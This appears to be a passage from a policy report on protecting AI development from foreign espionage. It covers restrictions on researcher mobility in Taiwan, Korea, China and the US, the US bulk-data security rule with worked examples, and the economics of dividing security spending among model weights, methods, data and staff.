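Taiwan tries to stop Chinese companies from hiring its engineers. In 2021 its labour ministry told job sites and headhunters to remove advertisements for posts in China. A 2022 law requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before travelling to China, including for a period after they leave the job. However, recruiters can conceal their identity by working through other companies. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were examining 11 Chinese companies for illegal poaching. They accused one of them, the chipmaker SMIC, of using a subsidiary registered in Samoa to pose as a foreign investor. SMIC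 did not immediately respond to reporters.

South Korea relies more on employers to restrict where experts work. A 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies ask designated specialists to agree not to join foreign competitors, and courts can enforce these agreements. In 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix engineer, an expert in the memory used with AI chips, to stop working for the American company Micron until his two-year restriction ended that July. He faced a penalty of 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day he disobeyed. As this case shows, such restrictions can also obstruct ordinary competition between companies in allied countries.

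California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. British law allows such agreements if they are reasonable, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. A year is long enough for many AI methods to go out of date, but keeping researchers out of the field for that long makes jobs with these restrictions less attractive.

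### China's limits on its own experts

In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that American authorities would detain them as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. This was guidance rather than a published ban, so it is hard to know how many people it covers or whether officials still apply it the same way.

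The clearest case of 2026 is Manus, a start-up founded in Beijing that makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Manus announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office to Singapore. In December Meta said it was buying Manus, which would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

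In March, China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* story based on three unnamed sources. Meta said its $2 billion purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law", The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

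On 27 April China's planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of the AI firm Manus. Dylan Loh, an academic at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, saw the decision as a signal that Beijing would act to prevent "talent, tech data and capital leakage" in priority fields, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). The exit ban is weaker evidence of an AI policy, since Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it investigates them.

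Beijing's action probably kept some expertise from Meta. It also gave future Chinese founders a reason to move abroad before they have built anything officials would want to keep, and to think carefully about accepting a later invitation to Beijing.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018. According to a department page from November 2021, its goals included prioritizing trade-secret cases and developing a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China had drawn into passing on technology. The initiative also covered unregistered political agents, supply chains and bribery by Chinese companies.

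The department justified the programme by saying about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure depends on whom prosecutors chose to charge and what they alleged, so it is not an estimate of China's share of all theft. Still, several cases were serious. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine.

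The same page lists a former Emory University professor who left his Chinese income off his tax returns, and a researcher who tried to take 21 vials of biological material to China. The researcher pleaded guilty to making false statements and was sentenced to time served. The failed prosecution of Xi in 2015 had shown how easily officials could mistake academic contact for theft, and the initiative gave them more reason to look at academics.

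*MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were still pending and many of the accused hackers were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The collapse of academic cases such as those against Gang Chen and Anming Hu is better evidence of poor judgement than the conviction rate.

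When Olsen ended the programme in February 2022, he defended the people who had run it. He said "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions and that the programme had focused attention on a real and growing threat. But he objected to grouping the cases under one country's name, because it had encouraged a belief that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said that people who distrust American investigators are less likely to tell them when China's government targets Chinese communities abroad.

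### What the suspicion cost

Yu Xie and colleagues published the best-known study of the initiative's effects, *Caught in the crossfire*, in 2023. They used a database of more than 200 million scientific papers to find authors with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later gave an address abroad. Scientists of Chinese descent also answered a separate online survey about their fears. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, reports the final figures.

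Two other teams used comparison groups. Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with Chinese institutions with those who had worked only with other foreign institutions. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used online CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students and researchers with others. Both teams measured how the gap between their groups changed over time, so anything that affected both groups equally should cancel out.

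| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 19,955 departures, 2010–2021; 1,304 survey responses | Departures rose 75% after 2018; 61% of respondents had considered leaving |
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 scientists with Chinese collaborators; 78,086 without | Medical and life-science papers fell 2%, and citations to them about 10%, relative to the comparison group |
| Flynn and colleagues | 129,223 doctoral students; 50,890 graduates of US institutions | Ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter US doctorates and 4% less likely to stay afterwards |

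The 75% figure overstates the initiative's effect because departures were already rising, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. At the growth rate up to then, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than actually did. Some of those 800 may have left because of the pandemic or because China was offering better jobs, and the study had no comparison group that could separate these causes.

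The survey, which ran from December 2021 to March 2022, found that 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Among the 445 who planned to avoid grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Still, 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American scientific leadership. The team acknowledged in its preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), that this was a convenience sample and that the answers might exaggerate the problem, since worried scientists had more reason to respond.

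Jia and colleagues have firmer evidence that investigations damaged research. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators. Scientists said they had become reluctant to start projects with colleagues in China and had changed topics. But the results cover the NIH investigations and the life sciences, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI research the China Initiative prevented.

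Many of the effects that Flynn and colleagues measured began around 2016, two years before the initiative existed, which complicates the case against it. The declines also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people who were probably Chinese Americans, though neither group was an obvious target. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. The researchers conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than formal policy. If they are right, ending the initiative in 2022 could have repaired only part of the damage.

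Computer science may have suffered less than these studies suggest. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had joined since 2018, which the paper takes as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But the sample included only current professors, so it can't show how many left. The paper also reports that the group grew by about 10% a year. Steady growth at that rate would mean that 49% of professors had seven years' experience or less even if nobody had left.

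Chinese state media now cite the American experience to argue against renewed scrutiny. 张梦然's *重启“中国行动计划”？* (2026), a commentary in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the arrest of an Indiana University researcher accused of smuggling bacterial DNA, which the newspaper calls routine laboratory material. The commentary argues that suspicion is destroying the openness that made the United States a scientific centre. It does not mention the Manus founders, whom Beijing had barred from leaving China three months earlier.

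### Where AI researchers train and where they stay

American AI depends heavily on people educated in China. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree. The second figure is lower partly because the list included marketing and design staff and covered only one company.

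*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had moved to other countries.

Only 10% left, but the ten included unusually capable people. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models.

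The supply of new researchers from abroad is a bigger worry. Among the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019, 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%, and nearly half of all authors had started their education in China. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that more of the best Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China. They may have been avoiding American hostility, but they also had better opportunities in China than earlier graduates did.

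DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese company can get with researchers trained in China. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution published data on the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. They found career records for 271 and reported that 145 of those (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be from 41% to 65%, depending on the careers of the other 85.

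Eighty of DeepSeek's authors had held an American affiliation at some point. They were the most cited group, and most are now in China. This doesn't show that the United States keeps few of the Chinese researchers it trains, because anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek is already much more likely to live in China. The figures show that American visa rules could never have affected at least two-fifths of the people who built DeepSeek's models.

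### Keeping people or keeping them out

In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected him of communism. Nobody ever proved that he had been a spy. Officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme. The delay made his knowledge of particular American weapons stale, but he could still train engineers and design new weapons.

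His case is the classic argument for keeping talented people, and it also applies to AI. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist quoted in the *Science and Technology Daily* commentary, thinks policies like the China Initiative may harm American security more than any loss of intellectual property. There are no good estimates of either harm.

ITIF, which wants tougher action against Chinese espionage, accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and often beneficial, but it regards insiders as the most damaging route for theft. Preventing researchers from leaving does not stop those who stay from secretly reporting to a foreign service.

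If a policy removed one spy from American laboratories but drove ten honest researchers to Chinese ones, it would be worthwhile only if the spy would have done more damage than all ten departures. The spy could have passed on new methods every month, so he would be more useful to China than any one of the researchers, whose inside knowledge would start to age when they left. But the researchers would also invent things for their new employers, and American laboratories would lose that work. Because spies are rare and a broad rule affects thousands of people, a rule based on nationality alone will seldom be worthwhile.

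Narrower rules are more likely to work. A government can refuse a visa to an applicant sponsored by a military institute, or a laboratory can keep a newcomer out of its most sensitive project, without frightening everyone of Chinese descent. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend research grants and more certainty about visas, which would help the United States keep the people it most wants to keep. Permanent residence would do more, because it would make a researcher's future in the country more secure and also exempt her from the deemed-export rule. Officials would therefore need to do any serious vetting before granting it.

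## Protecting the data used to build and run AI

Governments can restrict data without telling anyone where to live or work, which avoids some of the problems with rules for researchers. But AI companies and governments hold several kinds of data, and a measure that protects one kind may not protect another.

| Kind of data | What a foreign service could do with it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
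| Curated training sets | Help its own country's developers improve their models | Trade-secret law, contracts, limits on access |
| Records of users' questions and models' answers | Learn what officials and engineers are working on, or blackmail them | Early deletion, encryption, few readers |
| Government and military data used to adapt models | Learn what an army can see and what it misses | Classification, separate networks |
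| Bulk personal data | Choose people to approach, or train systems that recognise them | Limits on sales and foreign access |

Curated training sets, such as answers a company paid experts to write, often contain little information about identifiable people. Privacy law therefore doesn't protect this data much, and the company has to guard it as it does its other secrets.

Deletion is the surest protection for users' conversations, but companies want them for training and courts sometimes want them as evidence. In May 2025, the US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Careless storage is a more basic problem. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

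Military data can be valuable for training models and for what it reveals. Ukraine's OCHI system, which gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage by December 2024, Reuters reported. An army can use such footage to train a model to spot targets, and an enemy with a copy could study what the drones overlook. Models can also leak their training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to repeat more than 10,000 passages of it word for word. An army that adapts a language model to secret documents should therefore guard the adapted model's weights as closely as the documents.

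Bulk personal data is the easiest to obtain because companies sell it. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes how researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and paid American data brokers 12 to 32 cents a record. They bought information on nearly 30,000 service members, including home addresses, health conditions and finances, for less than $10,000. In April 2026 US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf.

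### The American test, step by step

The US Justice Department's data security programme, set out in 28 CFR Part 202, mainly covers bulk personal data. President Biden ordered it in February 2024, and most of the rule took effect on 8 April 2025. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), it took full effect on 6 October 2025, when the remaining audit and reporting duties began. *Data Security*, the department's overview of the programme, describes the rules as "effectively export controls".

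An American company first has to work out who would get access to the data. The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", who include foreign companies headquartered in one of those countries or at least half owned from one, people who live mainly in one, and foreigners who work for those companies or for the six countries' governments.

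Under the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), residence and employment matter more than citizenship, which makes the rule much narrower than screening by nationality. A Chinese citizen in California counts as a US person. A Russian living in Germany is a covered person only if he works for a covered company or government, or if the department has listed him individually.

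The company then checks the type and amount of data against these thresholds:

| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Genetic sequences and test results | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
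| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

The count covers everything the company has given the same foreign party in the previous 12 months. Removing names or encrypting the records doesn't lower it, for good reason. In 2019, *New York Times* reporters used supposedly anonymous phone data to track a senior defence official from the Pentagon to his home.

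The rule covers two kinds of government-related data in any amount: precise location data from listed sensitive areas, and sensitive personal data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers. An American broker that knowingly sold even one of the Duke team's records to a buyer in China would now break the rule.

Finally, the company looks at the type of deal. The rule bans data brokerage, which means selling or licensing the data or making a similar commercial exchange. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements if the company follows federal security requirements, which include masking or encrypting the data. But it bans these agreements too if they involve bulk genetic or similar biological data.

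An American company can sell the data to a buyer in any other foreign country if the contract bars the buyer from reselling it to a country of concern or a covered person. The seller must report a known or suspected breach of that ban within 14 days. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) also lists exemptions, including financial services, telecommunications and the data that regulators need to approve a drug. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

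### A medical chatbot

Suppose an American start-up trains a medical chatbot on the records of 12,000 American patients and wants to sell subscriptions to a hospital group in Shanghai. The hospital group is a covered person because its headquarters are in China. Health records count toward the threshold even without names, and 12,000 patients is over it.

The deal could be a banned sale of data, even though it looks like a sale of software. The Department of Justice gives a similar example in its rule. An American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern licenses a chatbot to customers worldwide, including its parent company. The chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on. The department treats the licence as data brokerage because the subsidiary knows, or should know, that a user could extract the records. After Nasr and colleagues' experiment, the start-up can't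 assume that its own chatbot is safe and would need to test it for leaks. The department does not specify in the example how much testing would be enough.

The answer changes with the details:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The records cover 9,000 patients | Too few to trigger the rule |
| They include genetic sequences from 150 patients | Over the genetic threshold, so a chatbot that could reveal them is banned |
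| The start-up hires an engineer in Shanghai to manage the original health database | Allowed with the security measures |
| The engineer is a Chinese citizen living in Boston | Not restricted, unless the department has listed the engineer |
| The customer is a French hospital | Allowed with a promise not to resell the data |

### Ways round the rule

Buyers can get around the thresholds by splitting a purchase among several brokers. If five American brokers each sell 9,000 different health records to the same Chinese company, the company gets 45,000 records and no broker crosses the threshold. The rule bans deals designed to evade it, so a broker who knew of the plan would be breaking the law, but brokers who had never heard of one another might not be.

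Front companies are another problem, because a buyer in a third country can promise not to resell the data and then secretly resell it. Even genetic data can reach people in China through a supplier. In one of the department's examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its database with a foreign cloud company that employs people living in a country of concern to manage it. The arrangement is lawful if there is no sign that the American company set it up to evade the rule.

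The definition of brokerage also excludes data that the recipient collected directly from the people it describes. An American can therefore type their medical history into a Chinese chatbot, even though an American hospital couldn't sell patients' medical histories in bulk to the chatbot's owner. The rule usually doesn't cover model answers collected for distillation either, because they seldom concern identifiable people.

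For the same reason, the rule does little to protect curated training sets. It excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it would not stop a company from selling expert-written mathematics answers to a Chinese laboratory. It also excludes lawfully public data, which includes much of what developers collect from the web. Restricting American sales of public pages would achieve little, since a Chinese developer can collect them itself.

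### China and Europe

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, classifies data mainly by how much harm its misuse could do to the country. "Core data" concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and gets the strictest protection. "Important data" is the next class down, and ministries and regional governments list what it includes in catalogues.

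A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before sending important data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally also needs an assessment once it has exported personal information on more than a million people since the start of the year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. The count combines exports to all foreign recipients, unlike the American one, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing the data among buyers.

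China's rules for cars class some data that isn't about individuals as important data, including data on charging networks and on traffic around military sites. In January 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that China would not let the company send training video abroad, and that the US government would not let it train its system in China. Tesla had instead used videos of Chinese streets from the internet, which shows how public data can weaken an export ban.

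The European Union's main privacy law, the GDPR, protects individuals' rights and does not single out hostile states. It applies to any amount of personal data but not to truly anonymous data, which the American rule can cover. Companies can send personal data to countries whose protections the EU has approved, or to other countries under safeguards such as standard contracts. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China could open it remotely. TikTok said it would appeal and that it had never received a request from Chinese authorities for European users' data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud companies to guard against unlawful foreign-government access to non-personal data.

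Governments generally restrict data leaving the country more than data coming in. The Department of Justice says its rule does not restrict Americans from obtaining data from a covered person. American intelligence agencies also buy commercial data, as advisers to the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report released in 2023. China exempts personal data that companies collect abroad, process in China and send out again, provided they add no Chinese personal information or important data.

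### Sharing data for research

The American rule allows some scientific cooperation. An American researcher may share bulk genetic data with a colleague in China for a joint paper if no money or other valuable benefit changes hands. If a Chinese university pays for the study and requires the data in return, the department treats the grant as banned brokerage. This distinction does little for security, because the colleague in China receives the same data either way.

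Other restrictions affect researchers more directly. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in the six countries of concern from its controlled-access databases, which include genetic data from cancer patients. Two years earlier, the Chinese academic database CNKI had cut off many foreign universities from some of its theses and statistical yearbooks. The studies of the China Initiative cover earlier years, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from these restrictions.

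### Enforcement so far

Licata, who helped run the American programme at the Justice Department, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department issued guidance in April 2025. He was still calling for its first civil enforcement actions. The administration requested no money for the programme for fiscal 2027, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata has an interest in a programme he helped build, but the lack of a funding request supports his account. That lack is harder to reconcile with the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule*, which describes the department's enforcement efforts as comparable to those for export-control violations.

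Enforcers have many possible violations to investigate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, found 33 data brokers that had told California they sold or shared data in 2025 with governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These disclosures don't prove that any broker violated the federal rule, because they also cover the three months before the rule took effect and some of the data may have fallen below its thresholds.

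The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a related 2024 law, which bans brokers from providing sensitive data to those four countries or companies they control. In February 2026 the FTC sent letters to 13 unnamed brokers that were offering information on who was in the armed forces, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026).

Private lawyers have acted on the rule faster than the Justice Department has. The rule gives individuals no explicit right to sue, so plaintiffs cite alleged violations to support claims under wiretapping law. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let one such case proceed against Index Exchange, a Canadian advertising company. A user of a Bible website alleges that the company passed his IP address and advertising identifiers to the Chinese-owned shopping platform Temu, according to Haynes Boone's *Federal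 Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Amid Alleged DOJ Bulk Data Rule*. The judge has not decided whether the allegations are true or whether Temu is a covered person.

Orrick's *Lenovo Class Action Tests New ‘Bulk Transfer’ Theory for Web Tracking Data* (2026) describes a similar California case alleging that the computer maker Lenovo shared Americans' browsing data with its Chinese parent. Lenovo denies transferring data in breach of the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo denies allegations of transferring data to China*. Such lawsuits may prompt advertisers to check where their data goes, but plaintiffs can sue only over transfers they can detect.

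### Data that has already gone

Restricting future data sales cannot recover records that have already been stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Many of the files listed relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which is much of what an intelligence recruiter needs to choose someone to approach. American officials blamed China, which said criminals, not the state, were responsible.

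In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of China's military with stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax. The attorney general, William Barr, said such thefts could help China develop AI tools and select intelligence targets. China denied that its government or military engaged in cyber theft. Barr did not identify an AI model that the stolen data had improved. The Justice Department's overview of the data programme lists AI development among the dangers, but it does not identify such a model either.

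Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers would do little to improve a language model. They are much more useful for linking records about the same person, which can help an intelligence service find, for example, an official with large debts. Face scans, medical images and genetic data are better material for training AI, such as recognition systems or medical models. But outsiders would struggle to separate the effect of stolen records from that of data the developer collected lawfully. The public evidence that foreign adversaries use Americans' data to find and watch people is therefore stronger than the evidence that the data has improved their AI.

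## How protection is divided among assets and who pays

An AI company can't protect its weights, methods, data and staff equally well, so someone has to decide how to divide security spending among them and who pays for it. Security planners often spend most where the expected loss is highest, meaning the likelihood of an attempt multiplied by its chance of success and the damage it would do. This works reasonably well for fires and floods, but it can fail badly against spies, because they study the defences before choosing where to attack.

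### When the thief picks the route

Suppose a foreign service wants a company's weights and has time for one attempt. It can break in over the network, which works 20% of the time, recruit an insider (30%), or take over the account of an outside partner who already has access (25%). The service will recruit an insider because that is most likely to work, so halving the network risk leaves the overall risk at 30%. A company that doesn't know which route the service will choose might treat all three as equally likely, and so wrongly estimate that halving the network risk lowers the overall risk from 25% to about 22%.

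| What the company does | Network | Insider | Partner's access | Risk from the thief's best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Halves the network risk | 10% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Halves the insider risk | 20% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Takes 7.5 points off insiders and 2.5 off partners | 20% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Cuts every route by a fifth | 16% | 24% | 20% | 24% |

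Halving the insider risk helps by only five points, because the service then switches to the partner's account. The company does better if it keeps securing whichever route is currently best for the thief, and secures both once two are equally good. *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that a defender who must commit resources before the attacker chooses a target should always make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even when the two sides value the targets differently. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the product formula, which the Department of Homeland Security was using to protect American infrastructure, for similar reasons. It recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence.

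The same reasoning applies to a choice between assets. If a thief values a company's weights at $10 billion and has a 10% chance of stealing them, an attempt is worth $1 billion to the thief. If the thief values a training method at $6 billion and has a 30% chance of stealing it, an attempt is worth $1.8 billion. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on protecting the method, although the weights are more valuable, until the chance of losing the method falls to about 17%.

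A patient intelligence service can try all three routes, in which case strengthening any defence lowers the overall risk. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 58%. Halving the network risk now lowers the total to 53%, and halving the insider risk lowers it to 49%. A company facing a state that can make repeated attempts shouldn't neglect its less attractive routes altogether.

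The company also has to allow for what the thief can learn beforehand. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of working, and plan B, with a 60% chance. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A when it won't, splitting the defence between the two plans saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for the obvious choice of putting everything into stopping B. An intelligence service's hackers can often probe a network quietly before the service decides whether to recruit someone, so a company has similar reason to split its defences.

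The last row of the table may matter most for governments. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compared guarding sites one at a time with spending on intelligence and other measures that can protect all of them. In the table's example, counterintelligence that made every route a fifth less likely to succeed would reduce the risk to 24%, slightly lower than halving the insider risk alone would. It would also protect other companies targeted by the same intelligence service.

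### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the best-known answer to how much a company should spend on security. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the company spends *z* to lower the chance of success to *S*, its net gain is (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*. It should stop spending when another dollar of security reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

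Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. They tried two families of formula for how *S* falls with spending. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it was usually well below that.

Suppose a theft would cost a company $10 billion and has a 30% chance of happening. The expected loss is $3 billion, so the company should spend at most about $1.1 billion on protection. In one of the simpler formulas, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is, the ceiling is a quarter of the expected loss, or $750 million. Spending that much halves the chance of theft, which cuts the expected loss by $1.5 billion. Another $250 million would cut it by only about $214 million more, which is less than the extra spending.

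In one of the two families, a little security achieves almost nothing for an extremely exposed asset, so the company should concentrate on assets of moderate vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb's example of an extremely exposed asset is a planned sale of a business unit that has become nearly public knowledge. A research method, such as a training trick that 2,000 engineers already use, may be similarly exposed.

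The 37% figure does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case within the original assumptions where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss, and found that it could come close to 100% if one technical condition was relaxed. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that companies can buy security in small increments, which fits a shielded building poorly. A $2 billion facility that cut an expected loss from $3 billion to $500 million would be worth buying, even though it cost two-thirds of the original expected loss.

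They also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, because few people would accept a small chance of ruin in exchange for a good average outcome. The weights of a leading model may well be a national asset. The calculation still shows what a company will do if it considers only its own finances.

### Why the company stops too early

Suppose the same theft would cost the rest of the country another $30 billion, perhaps because a hostile army gets the model. That figure is invented, and the real one could be far larger or smaller. Under the same formula, the best amount for the country as a whole is $2.25 billion.

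| | No extra security | Company's choice: $750 million | Country's choice: $2.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Company's expected loss | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Rest of the country's expected loss | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Security spending plus all expected losses | $12 billion | $6.75 billion | $5.25 billion |

Raising security spending from $750 million to $2.25 billion would prevent $3 billion in expected losses. The company would save only $750 million of that, so it would lose $750 million on the $1.5 billion upgrade. Its managers could fully understand the threat and still refuse. A public contribution of $750 million would cover the loss, as long as the company had to complete the upgrade to receive it.

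Governments can close this gap in several ways, which differ mainly in who pays and whether a company can refuse.

| Approach | Who pays | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | Taxpayers fund the advice, companies fund the rest | Any company |
| Contract conditions | The government, through higher prices | Companies that don't sell to it |
| Legal duties | Companies, and eventually their customers | Developers below the threshold |
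| State-run facilities | Taxpayers | Projects that stay outside |

Voluntary help is the cheapest option and the quickest to start. Feith proposes a lasting "security compact" in which the government supplies classified warnings, help with vetting and a rapid response to incidents. In return, laboratories would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring and outside suppliers. This help makes each dollar spent on security more effective but doesn't make the company bear more of the country's loss, which is a good reason to attach the standards to the help.

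### Conditions in defence contracts

The US government has gone furthest through contracts. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement rules and its certification programme for contractors, according to Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework would bind companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

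The framework covers the theft of AI systems, risks from staff and suppliers, and incident reporting, according to the advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the provision. The framework must also consider the danger of slowing progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that the department must tailor its requirements by comparing their costs with their benefits. A proper comparison would count the country's losses as well as the contractor's.

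Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems and required a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. The act would pilot automated tools for checking how well AI systems' data is secured and establish the Pentagon's research security programme in permanent law. These measures mostly concern the Pentagon's own systems and the research it funds.

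Other proposals would give the government more information about its suppliers. Senate bill S. 4656 covers companies that provide frontier models to the Defense Department and counts the theft of model weights as a "covered incident" (GovInfo). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would combine reporting duties for large AI contractors with voluntary guidance.

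The Pentagon can pay directly for better security by requiring it in contracts, since a supplier can add the cost to its price. These requirements have less influence on a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Such a company would probably give up a $200 million contract that required $1.5 billion of security, unless it could use the security to win other business.

### Legal duties to secure models

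A law can apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements.

| Law | Who has to comply | Security duty | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers securing unreleased weights | 15 days for a critical safety incident |
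| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Without undue delay for a serious incident |

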